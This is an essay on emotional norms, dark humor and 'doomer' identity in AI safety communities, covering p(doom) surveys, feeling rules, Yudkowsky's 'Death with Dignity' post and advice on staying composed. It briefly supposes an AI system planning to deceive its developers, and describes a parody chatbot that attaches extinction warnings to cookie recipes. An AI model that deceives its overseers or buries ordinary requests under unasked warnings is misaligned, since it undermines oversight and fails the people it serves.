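# Gallows humor, doomer identity and emotional norms in AI safety communities

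## The communities that expect doom and their unwritten rules about feeling

AI risk communities are overlapping groups of people who take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Their members read the same websites and go to the same events, and in a few cities they share offices and houses. Over roughly twenty years they have developed their own jokes and labels, along with unwritten rules about how frightened or calm a person ought to seem. Members disagree about these rules, sometimes bitterly.

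### The groups and where they meet

The oldest of the groups formed in the mid-2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote many essays on how to reason better. Many readers of those essays call themselves rationalists, and their main website, LessWrong, began as his blog. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Long before very capable AI seemed near, its staff were studying how people might lose control of it. Yudkowsky believes that companies that build superintelligent AI will by default lose control of it, and that catastrophe will follow.

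The effective altruism movement began separately, around 2010 and largely in Oxford. Its adherents use evidence and arithmetic to decide where a donation or a career does the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing extinction does more good than nearly anything else, and donors close to the movement have paid for much of the work on AI risk.

Safety staff at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are in an odd position because their employers are building the thing they fear. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to object to the number. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a figure of at least 10% and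 called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

A milder concern is shared well beyond the safety teams. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The stated worry is that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and employees could sign without expecting extinction.

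These groups overlap most in Berkeley, California. Their best-known hub there is Lighthaven, a former hotel that is now a conference and research center. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both Lighthaven and LessWrong. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that the guest list for the December 2025 Secular Solstice, an annual winter gathering of songs and speeches, included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The organizers offered beds at Lighthaven to people from out of town. Raymond Arnold, who created the gathering, helps run both LessWrong and Lighthaven, and has described the job as that of a "village priest".

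The AI safety community is somewhat like a village. Many members in Berkeley live in group houses with other members, whereas an anxious employee in an ordinary workplace can at least go home to people who talk about something else. A housemate may also be a colleague, and may know the person who reads one's next grant application, so comments over dinner about the end of the world can reach people with a say in the speaker's career.

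### Doom and p(doom)

In these circles, "doom" means human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI, and a person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to it. There are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so the number reflects how convincing a person finds a chain of arguments that AI will far surpass people, that its makers will fail to control it, and that nobody will stop them in time. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone offering such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

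People also mean different things by "doom". Scribner notes that some count only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanent loss of control, after which most people "could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). That loss of control is already doom under the wider definition, but only a step towards it under the narrow one.

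Well-known figures differ widely on the probability of doom. The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) run from 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and more than 95% for Yudkowsky, through 46% for Christiano, down to 10–20% for Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame.

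Safety specialists differ nearly as much when they are all asked the same question. In February 2026 the organizers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in the field asked attendees, many of whom know one another, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

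AI researchers at large give lower figures. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the field's top venues. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline attached, was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. Visitors to a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, answering almost the same question beforehand, averaged 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Presumably people who attend such an event are already worried about the risk.

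Some researchers complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey was biased toward alarm, and AI Impacts, which ran it, has taken money from funders who promote effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that enthusiasts drove the result, but it does not show that the guesses are reliable, and Grace does not claim that they are.

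In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking for probabilities is a mistake because it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). They received 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they contacted, compared with 15% for Grace and colleagues, so their sample may be less representative. The two results are still compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and worry more about misinformation.

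In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the summit's, because the summit question covered disempowerment without mass death. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Concern may well have spread since 2023 and 2024, although people can also want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections.

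Differences in reading may partly explain why insiders give so much higher numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the experts it surveyed knew little about the core concepts of AI safety. This fits the insiders' belief that outsiders have not encountered the arguments, but it fits equally well with the suspicion that people who find the arguments gripping are the ones who go on to study them.

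### Feeling rules

None of these numbers determines how a person should feel. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% may cry in the evenings while someone who puts it at 95% is cheerful. Most of the vocabulary sociologists use for what happens between a belief and a mood goes back to a 1979 article by Arlie Hochschild of the University of California, Berkeley, *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure*.

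Hochschild's starting point was that people try to change their feelings as well as hide or fake them. She called this effort emotion work. It can mean summoning a missing feeling or suppressing an unwelcome one. People do this through thoughts (looking at the situation another way), the body (breathing slowly to stop shaking) or expression (smiling in the hope of feeling happier). Feeling rules are the standards by which people judge when this work is needed. They cover which emotion fits a situation, how strong it should be and how long it should last. They mostly go unspoken until somebody breaks one and is told "you should be grateful" or "you have no right to be jealous".

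A funeral shows how these rules work. A young man who hardly knew his dead uncle feels bored in the chapel. He notices that boredom is wrong here, so he thinks about his aunt going home to an empty house until he feels sad. He is doing emotion work to follow a feeling rule. If he had kept a solemn face but stayed bored, he would have followed only a display rule, which governs what people show. The rules also vary with the person. The widow may laugh at an old story about her husband and everybody will be glad, but a distant acquaintance who sobs louder than she does will attract looks.

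Suppose one guest at a party in Berkeley asks another for her p(doom). She has been asked for a number, but how she says it will also affect what people think of her. If she says "eighty percent" with a shaking voice, she may seem unstable. If she says it as flatly as a weather report, she may seem callous. If she jokes, the person beside her may feel relieved or insulted. Members who have written about such moments describe the same bind between sounding crazy and sounding cold. The custom of answering in probabilities offers one way out, since a percentage lets a person state a terrible belief without expressing any feeling, though outsiders find the habit strange.

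People may adjust the probabilities they state to suit their listeners. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older poll of 44 people working on AI risk, noticed afterward that they had unintentionally given oddly low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people whom high numbers might put off. This is one person's memory, and it concerns the arrival of AI rather than doom, but it suggests that display rules can affect even what looks like a plain statement of belief. The comment doesn't show whether people also give higher numbers to listeners who expect doom.

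Newcomers sometimes state the feeling rule in plain words because they have not yet absorbed it. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced a move into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives not knowing "how much I ought to be worried" as one reason for joining the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute. Until then, climate change had been Gowers's "anxiety of choice". The word "ought" expresses a feeling rule in Hochschild's sense, because Gowers treats worry as something that can be too large or too small for the facts and is trying to get the amount right.

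Hochschild added that feeling rules depend on how people define the situation, and here the definition is disputed. Grief is a sensible response if extinction is likely within ten years, but it looks like a symptom if extinction is a remote conjecture. Arguments about how to feel therefore keep turning into arguments about how likely extinction is.

### Four answers to one question

Members of AI safety communities disagree about how people who expect doom should behave toward one another. Some favor joking, saying that laughter helps people live with a prospect they cannot bear to think about all day. The most debated text here is Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which appeared on April Fools' Day in 2022. Others ask for composure, arguing that frightened people think badly. Yudkowsky put this view most bluntly at the 2025 Solstice, when he called going insane because the world is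 ending a "skill issue." Others hold that fear and grief are fitting responses and that people who hide them end up alone with them, so the community should make room for both. Still others suspect that the community produces much of its own fear, and they would examine the group's habits before deciding how to express that fear.

One person can hold several of these views; Yudkowsky, for instance, seems to hold two. The views conflict mainly when someone expects everyone around them to cope the same way they do. People also disagree about what to call those who expect doom, since "doomer" can be an insult or a label adopted with pride.

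### What the evidence can show

Most of what anyone knows about emotional norms in these communities comes from forum posts. A post is decent evidence that its writer felt some pressure, and the replies show whether a few others recognized it. But posts don't reliably show how common the pressure is, because forums overrepresent people who like to write and probably people with complaints. A researcher who feels fine about working on extinction risk has little reason to write an essay saying so, and one who felt bad enough to leave may have stopped posting.

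Journalists offer an outsider's view and get people to speak on the record. They also favor newsworthy events, such as a night when nearly five hundred people sing together about the end of the world, over ordinary days at the office.

Surveys are better for counting, but the people who run them have mostly asked about beliefs. Hardly anyone has asked members how they feel or how they think their colleagues feel, and a study of unwritten rules would need those answers. Surveys at events also reach only the people who attend. After the February 2026 summit, one critic complained that the guest list leaned toward people who already shared a set of views, and the organizers agreed that this was a fair thing to say about an event on extinction risk.

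Controlled studies, which compare people who had some experience with similar people who did not, are the best way to establish cause, but researchers have done almost none on these communities. Controlled findings on whether dark jokes help people cope, or whether moods spread from person to person, come from other groups, and applying them here needs an argument each time. For example, ambulance crews joke about other people's deaths after they happen, while people who expect doom joke about their own deaths, which they expect at an unknown date, among friends who disagree about whether doom is coming.

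## Joking about doom and the "Death with Dignity" dispute

Members of AI risk communities who joke about doom mostly defend the habit on practical grounds. If a woman announces at dinner that everyone at the table may be dead in ten years, somebody has to comfort her, argue with her or change the subject. If she says cheerfully that she has stopped saving for retirement, she still tells them what she believes, but they can laugh and carry on with dinner.

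The remark also helps the speaker find out whether a new colleague shares her expectation. One who laughs probably does, or at least knows the arguments for it, while one who responds by explaining pension plans probably doesn't. She learns this without asking how frightened the colleague is or admitting any fear herself.

Jokes may also make the dread easier to live with. AI progress had upended one LessWrong commenter's picture of the world within a few years. The commenter wrote that the situation sometimes seems so absurd that all one can do is laugh, shrug and go back to what one was doing, and considered this a healthy response. Laughing in this way doesn't require pretending that the danger has gone away.

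### Freud and Obrdlik on gallows humor

In gallows humor, people joke about a disaster they expect to suffer. The classic account is Sigmund Freud's 1927 paper *Humour* (published in English in 1928), which gives the example of a criminal who, on his way to the gallows on a Monday, remarks that the week is off to a good start. Anyone watching expects him to weep or rage and prepares to share some of that emotion, but the joke makes this unnecessary. Freud thought that the listener's pleasure comes from being spared the emotion, and that the joker has already spared himself in the same way.

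Freud explained how the joker manages it through the super-ego, the part of the mind that in his theory takes over the role of the parents. The super-ego is usually strict, but in humor it speaks to the frightened self as a kind adult speaks to a child, and treats the danger as small enough to laugh at.

Freud also imagined the criminal saying that it hardly matters if a fellow like him hangs, since the world won't come to an end. He found this wise but not humorous, because humor "is not resigned; it is rebellious." People who expect doom could not use this consolation, because they are joking about the end of the world.

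Freud wrote that humor comforts by repudiating reality, and he grouped it with neurosis, delusion and intoxication as a way of escaping suffering, though one that leaves the joker sane. This part of his theory is awkward for rationalists, who pride themselves on facing reality. They could answer that a condemned man who jokes knows he is about to hang and only refuses to let the fact crush him.

The theory also suggests why these jokes often fail with outsiders. A joke can only spare people a feeling they were about to have. Someone who regards extinction by AI as science fiction wasn't about to feel afraid, so the joke seems odd or callous.

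In a 1942 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Antonin Obrdlik examined what such jokes did for people in Czechoslovakia under Hitler. According to *Gallows Humor*, a student project by Mary Lopez, Obrdlik held that gallows humor strengthens the morale of oppressed people and undermines that of their oppressors, so the amount of joking indicates how much strength a people has left. When the destruction of the nation was complete, all humor stopped, and it returned only later.

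The historian Jana Starek (2009) describes a dead hen found hanging from the door handle of a police station in a Moravian village soon after the German occupation began. A note explained that the hen would rather take its own life than give Hitler an egg. A few days after the invasion of 1968, a drawing of a hanged hen appeared among the leaflets.

The hen joke was aimed at an enemy, whoever opened the station door. Jokes about AI doom lack a comparable target, because the machine that the jokers fear does not exist yet and some of them work for the companies trying to build it. Obrdlik's other idea, that joking is a sign of remaining morale, is easier to apply here. If it is right, an end to the jokes on LessWrong would be a reason to worry.

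The comparison is also difficult because, as *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* points out, early research dealt with jokes told by the victims of a misfortune, while many people now enjoy dark jokes about things that don't directly affect them. Whether people who joke about AI doom count as victims depends on whether they are right about AI. Neither Freud's essay nor Obrdlik's study is an experiment, and later studies of other groups measured whether such humor helps.

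### What insiders find funny

According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Yudkowsky thought that AI safety should take the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" insofar as it had lost its focus on extinction. The joke name is narrower than "AI safety", which can also cover a chatbot that swears or a car that brakes too late. Insiders find it funny because it looks like the name of a philosophical school whose only doctrine is that AI should not kill everyone.

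On April Fools' Day 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum announced Deepgeek, an imaginary chatbot that promotes safety by constantly warning its users of doom. The name plays on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model generated most of the post. A user who asks for a cookie recipe first receives its "extinction relevance" (12%) and the probability that AI will have ended civilization by 2072 (99.7%). A user who wants vegan pizza in Seattle gets directions to raw lichen twelve miles away, on the grounds that agriculture leads to civilization and civilization leads to AI. The post also includes a mock proof of safety, which argues that people want to build advanced AI less the more often Deepgeek mentions doom, so infinitely many mentions reduce the risk of extinction to zero.

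This kind of parody mocks the community itself. Members recognize the habit of giving decimal places for quantities nobody can measure, and of giving a warning whatever the question was. They also recognize the worry that all this leaves people too miserable to work. A parody lets someone raise that worry without accusing anyone in particular.

"Dying with Whimsy", a LessWrong essay, takes its title from Yudkowsky's "dignity". Written after programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had become everyday tools, it predicts that AI will transform the world within about one to four years and puts the chance of a bad ending at 50:50. It advises readers to sing karaoke, take the trip, befriend people who are embarrassing in the same way they are, and wear the cat ears they have always wanted to wear. It also advises them to keep doing useful work, avoid dangerous sports and sort out their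 plans for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. The advice is humorous but sincere. One commenter worried that writing about doom as if it were nearly certain is counterproductive. That criticism fits the essay's title and tone better than its forecast, since 50:50 odds are far from certain.

In 2026 several organizations paid people to take the message to strangers, with varying amounts of humor. The Frame Fellowship in the San Francisco Bay Area supported 11 content creators from January to March. Its founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that more than 150 people applied, and that the fellows produced over 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* adds that 60% of each creator's output had to concern AI's effects on society,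 which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, runs a similar program, the *Digital Media Accelerator*, for creators who can explain these risks to their audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has worked with YouTubers on videos with clickbait titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

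The "Plz Don't Kill Us" fellowship was deliberately silly. Its name is a plea for human survival in text-message spelling, and its website uses rainbow-colored Comic Sans. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes how nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at Lighthaven for July 2026, on condition that each posted a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm every day. Anyone who missed the deadline had to leave. MIRI paid part of the cost. Ronny Fernandez, one of the founders, said that a fellowship like this turns into an indoctrination camp by accident unless its organizers try very hard to prevent it, so they told the fellows that they didn't have to mention AI at all. He also didn't want fellows posing as doomers to impress their mentors. Even so, Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of their videos and never saw one that argued against taking extinction seriously.

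The reporter also saw posters the fellows had made at a protest in San Francisco that month. One read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". On another, the fellows demanded the return of "OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE". Many people who fear AI began as enthusiasts for technology. In 1996 Yudkowsky himself was urging humanity to reach the singularity (the point at which AI outruns human understanding) as fast as possible, as Palladium recounts. The poster's wording echoes that of people who want their country back, but it refers to a future that never happened. An opera singer among the fellows felt embarrassed at the protest and thought it made the group easy to mock. Her friends outside the program don't follow AI, and they already wince when she brings it up.

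### The argument of "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong on April 1, 2022. He began by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He imagined researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks finding signs that a system was planning to deceive people. Managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would continue because rivals were close behind. If the most careful companies stopped, he wrote, another company would destroy the world about a year later.

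It is hard for researchers to stay motivated when the chance of survival is so close to zero that doubling it still leaves it at 0% after rounding. Yudkowsky suggested the more attainable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity, by which he meant having made a more serious attempt to survive.

He then measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1:999 to 2:998, almost exactly double, and so earns about one bit of dignity. A project that raises the chance from one in two to two in three also earns one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, even though it adds about 167 times as many percentage points. This measure lets people working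 on a nearly hopeless problem see that they are making progress.

Because bits add up, ten projects worth one bit each would multiply the odds of survival by 1,024, raising a 0.1% chance to just over 50%. An imaginary questioner in the post asked whether enough dignity might therefore mean that nobody dies. Yudkowsky agreed that it might in principle, but told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected only a handful of useful projects and much more bad news.

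Thinking in terms of dignity mostly changes how the work feels rather than which work people choose. Higher log odds of survival always mean a higher probability of survival, so someone seeking dignity and someone seeking survival will make the same choice between two projects whose effects they know. They can disagree about gambles, though. A scheme that is equally likely to double or halve a 0.1% chance of survival adds almost nothing to the expected log odds, but it raises the average chance to 0.125%.

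Much of the post consists of questions and answers about conduct. Yudkowsky considered it undignified to give up, or to act as if a clever plan will work because everyone is dead otherwise. He argued that people who allow themselves one such assumption go on to make more, and that someone who makes three, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He also ruled out lies to keep people's spirits up and desperate, unethical schemes, which he thought would do damage without saving anyone.

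In one answer, Yudkowsky told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because it would associate belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions. He said they could have a breakdown in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. This is an unusually open statement of a display rule, a norm about when and how to show emotion.

The post's last question is whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answered "Why, of course!" but then partly retracted this by calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. Asked which of these two accounts readers should believe, he replied that they must work out what is true.

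A colleague at MIRI soon explained, in a comment Yudkowsky endorsed, that two parts of the post were jokes. The title was a joke because "death with dignity" isn't really a strategy, and the last answer was a joke because it pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. The pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to think in these terms. In a survey the year before, five of them had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five gave humanity at least a 30% chance. MIRI did change its strategy two years later, when it made public communication and policy its top priority (MIRI, 2024). It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development.

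### The replies

The post drew more than 500 comments. A reader called AI_WAIFU began a reply with "Fuck. That. Noise." and rejected the post's framing. Whatever the odds, AI_WAIFU wrote, trying to help humanity die with dignity feels like giving up, and nobody works as hard for dignity as for something they want. AI_WAIFU wanted a "catgirl volcano lair" and, if the world survived, did not want to look back and remember having settled for less. AI_WAIFU heard resignation in Yudkowsky's joke and answered with a joke that was, in Freud's terms, rebellious.

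AI_WAIFU also complained that the post betrayed the spirit of Yudkowsky's own fiction, whose hero never accepts defeat. Another reader replied that such heroes have magic and do not exist. A commenter who loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's refusal thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation. Since minds differ, this commenter advised people to try both attitudes and keep the one that worked.

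One reader felt close to "going crazy" on seeing how many upvotes the post had. They hadn't enjoyed it and didn't think it would make them happier or more productive, so they asked why others liked it. Someone replied that the post, along with a technical report describing an alignment strategy that wouldn't work, had shown that "we actually have no idea what to do", and that this had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. Another commenter, who admired the post, was relieved to no longer have to believe that the plans would succeed, and compared the relief to noticing one's feet on the ground.

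Another reader wrote that the post had made them cry. They asked for guidance on living with the idea of doom, and guessed that it hurts 10–40% of AI researchers badly. The percentage is only the reader's impression, though the account of their own reaction is first-hand.

The most developed alternative came from Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic that year, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish accepted the goal of maximizing the log odds and thought the strategy was the same under either name, but he objected to the word "dying". People who search for "dying with dignity" find pages about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and who may be peaceful but aren't fighting to survive. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind looks for the few cards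 that could still win the game, called outs, and plays as if one of them will come. She keeps playing carefully until the game is over, even though she knows she will probably lose.

Ladish's readers also saw problems with this slogan. Magic players can often work out what their outs are, but nobody knows all the outs for surviving AI. Someone who believes she has found the only one may act recklessly to protect it and ruin better chances she never noticed. One commenter pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so the harm done by even a few reckless readers could outweigh the good done by many encouraged ones. Another defended Yudkowsky's word "dignity", arguing that people may be better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in death. Ladish admitted being unsure whether the new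 slogan would suit people in general.

### Whether the joke spread despair

Critics of this kind of humor argue that if readers can't tell a joke from a sincere statement, the joke may spread despair while its author can still deny having meant it. Defenders reply that the joke made candor possible.

Many readers were confused. One asked, "completely seriously", how people on LessWrong could help now that MIRI had changed to the Death With Dignity strategy. This reader had believed the title, one of two things Yudkowsky's colleague identified as jokes. Another told the colleague that the confusion was unsurprising because the post contained jokes about which parts of it were jokes. In the comments, one person proposed wiring an electrode to a researcher's pleasure center and giving a colleague the switch. It is unclear whether this was satire, but someone replied with a suggestion for inducing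 blissful meditative states instead.

The evidence on despair is less clear. Besides the reader who wept, Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered, though the cause was Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, not this post alone. Ladish did not know how common the effect was. Others reported feeling more motivated, but readers who quietly gave up would not appear among the commenters. Most of these reactions were also to Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances, so a solemn version of the post could have had the same effect.

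The charge that Yudkowsky used the April Fools' Day date for deniability mostly fails, because he endorsed a comment that described nearly everything in the post as sincere. He did offer his readers a way out, writing that those who find comfort in more hopeful opinions would probably be happier and more productive if they kept them.

The defense is not much stronger, because Yudkowsky didn't need a joke to be candid. He had written about trying to "die with more dignity" in a published conversation the previous November, and Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it on days other than April Fools'. At most, the joke brought the idea more readers than a long chat log could, and some of them misunderstood it. One commenter who thought Yudkowsky had not foreseen the reaction still agreed that he shouldn't have framed the piece as an April Fools' post.

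Ladish himself now makes the point without joking. By 2026 he was telling strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, "I think we might all die." He told the audience at a Frame Fellowship event that The Philadelphia Inquirer covered that they usually swear and ask to hear more. This is his own account, and his charm may help. Speaking so plainly may be harder among colleagues, who might review his next grant application.

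## Staying composed, and the pressure to look calm

The core argument for composure is that distress does not change the size of the danger from AI, and people can reduce that danger only through what they do. A researcher who believes that AI may kill everyone within ten years still has to choose which experiment to run on Monday, and she will choose worse if she has been lying awake.

Yudkowsky posted the fullest recent version, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, on LessWrong in December 2025, around the time he spoke on the subject at the Solstice. He wrote it at Raymond Arnold's request and warned readers that it probably wouldn't help them.

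Some commenters strengthened the case. One suggested that people in certain groups get a sense of belonging from breaking down together, so it may help when a leader or friend openly advises against it. Another thought that people normally stay calm. This commenter had done no research, but had noticed that many people with a high p(doom) carry on almost undisturbed, as do many people facing their own deaths.

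### Three ways of staying sane

Yudkowsky's first method comes from writing fiction. Going mad as the world ends is a trope that people absorb from stories and then act out. A hack author might want the scene for its drama, but it doesn't help the character, and an intelligent character would see that. At about nine, Yudkowsky decided that being a clever child did not mean he had to become Raistlin Majere, the sickly, embittered wizard of a fantasy series. He now declines to play the tortured prophet that he thinks many journalists hope to interview.

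Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. He points out that a sentence about snow is made of words but is still about snow. Years ago he met someone who expected to build human-level AI and who, after talking to him, began agonizing over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes, because he thought the person had found a new way to be the center of the story. He applied the same standard to himself when he realized that his teenage enthusiasm for self-improving AI had been a mistake. He reviewed what had gone wrong and changed his policies, but made no great show of remorse.

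The third method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky expected this to sound useless, so he explained it with an example about getting out of bed. On the rare mornings when he uses the trick, he looks at where his mind keeps its next action and finds a picture of himself staying in bed. He replaces it with a picture of himself getting up, and a few seconds later he gets up.

The new picture feels like a prediction, but Yudkowsky treats it as a plan. If a man got up on time on three of the last ten mornings, an honest forecast for tomorrow is about 30%, and he would be fooling himself if he raised it to 100% to get himself moving. But he can plan to get up at seven without believing anything false, because a plan isn't a claim about what is likely. Yudkowsky thinks plans and predictions feel alike because the brain uses some of its predictive machinery to control movement.

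He handles the end of the world in the same way. He thinks someone who keeps telling herself that anybody would crack under this strain may be loading a plan to crack, and he does not load that plan himself. He would not call this deciding to expect sanity, because his chance of going insane is a factual question and he refuses to believe an answer because it is useful. When one commenter proposed expecting to stay sane because that is the most constructive attitude, the reply was that beliefs are meant to be true, and that anyone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan.

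Not everyone who stays calm is so strict. Michelle Hutchinson, who has worked for years in effective altruism, has a friend who thinks doom is likely and near, and who steadies herself by staying in the frame of "we will win". Yudkowsky has no reason to object if winning is the friend's plan, but he warns against talking oneself into believing it will happen. An onlooker couldn't tell which she is doing, and the friend may not always know either.

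### What "skill issue" means

In gaming slang, "skill issue" is a taunt for a player who blames the game after losing. Yudkowsky uses the phrase more gently in his stories, where the followers of a god of self-improvement tell one another that they have skill issues rather than problems. They mean that the difficulty can perhaps be solved, even if nobody present knows how, and not that anyone should feel ashamed of lacking a skill.

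He also applies the phrase "skill issue" only to "doing crazy things because the world is ending." If a person behaves strangely because her brain is short of a neurotransmitter, she has a medical problem, and medication will probably help her more than clearer thinking. He doubts that others can copy his methods, so he tells them to find their own.

Calling something a skill and then saying it can't be taught is odd, and a frightened reader may take the slogan as a rebuke whatever its author intended. Still, the slogan helped some people. Arnold had noticed himself drifting into melodrama about extinction and found it useful to hear that he could choose not to. Another commenter had once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked the commenter for helping to cure her. The commenter expected the same advice to be useless to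 more than 95% of people in her position, so the anecdote probably doesn't generalize far.

### Mood and duty

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's longtime colleague at MIRI, made a related argument in his essay "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" in about 2015. He observed that many people seem to carry an internal gauge of how grim things are and try to keep it accurate. When they hear about an earthquake, they become a little grimmer, or feel guilty if they don't.

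Soares thought a person's gauge of grimness was poorly suited to tracking the state of the world. It has perhaps seven to twelve settings, too few to represent billions of lives and an enormous possible future. If it tracked all of that, it would either stay at maximum permanently or swing with events on the other side of the planet. He would let grimness follow the task at hand instead, because it helps people buckle down when the work gets hard. Someone can look squarely at the state of the world, resolve to change it, and then enjoy a picnic. He also recommended dark humor, writing that "everybody's dying, after all."

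One reader pointed out that letting your mood follow the state of the world could still be worthwhile if it pushed you to act. Once people are doing all they can, more gloom makes them unhappy and helps nobody. Soares's advice therefore suits people who already work on AI safety better than those still deciding whether to start.

Hutchinson reaches a similar conclusion, though she starts out much more frightened. Her fear centers on her son, who might not live to adulthood. She was badly shaken when a friend's spouse received a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death, and then realized she couldn't put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI as high as 99%. She sometimes feels she ought to face this with her full emotions, but fears she would break if she did. It helps her when friends remind her that her duty is to improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She still wants to study how the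 future might go, in concrete detail and with probabilities, and compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it.

She asks less of people than Yudkowsky does. She doesn't regard distress as a failure of skill or taste. She accepts that some people may want to explore their feelings because it makes the danger more real to them or motivates them, and denies only that they owe it to anyone.

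### Objections to composure

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, objected that Yudkowsky had explained only what not to do. In Sotala's view, the approach of doom is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may no longer know how to respond sanely. Someone who has always hoped to leave a mark on the world, for example, has no obvious way to live if the world is going to end.

One person replied with a minimal plan, "Stay still, die quietly," adding that this already beats going crazy and that anyone who thinks of something better can switch to it. Others suggested putting some effort into preventing the disaster or helping people who are alive now, since good done today is real even if nobody remembers it. Another critic argued that sanity takes much more than sitting still, because a sane person must keep absorbing new information and acting sensibly on it. The disagreement is partly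 about what "sane" means. A comment clarified that the post was about people who stop meeting even their own low standards of sanity. Meeting those standards is a modest target, and it doesn't settle Sotala's question about how to live.

A commenter called Cole had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". Cole used to read *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, before bed and slept badly. After a girlfriend suggested a connection, Cole stopped reading it and slept well again. Cole hadn't noticed the cause, so in this case there was no drama to give up and no story with Cole at its center.

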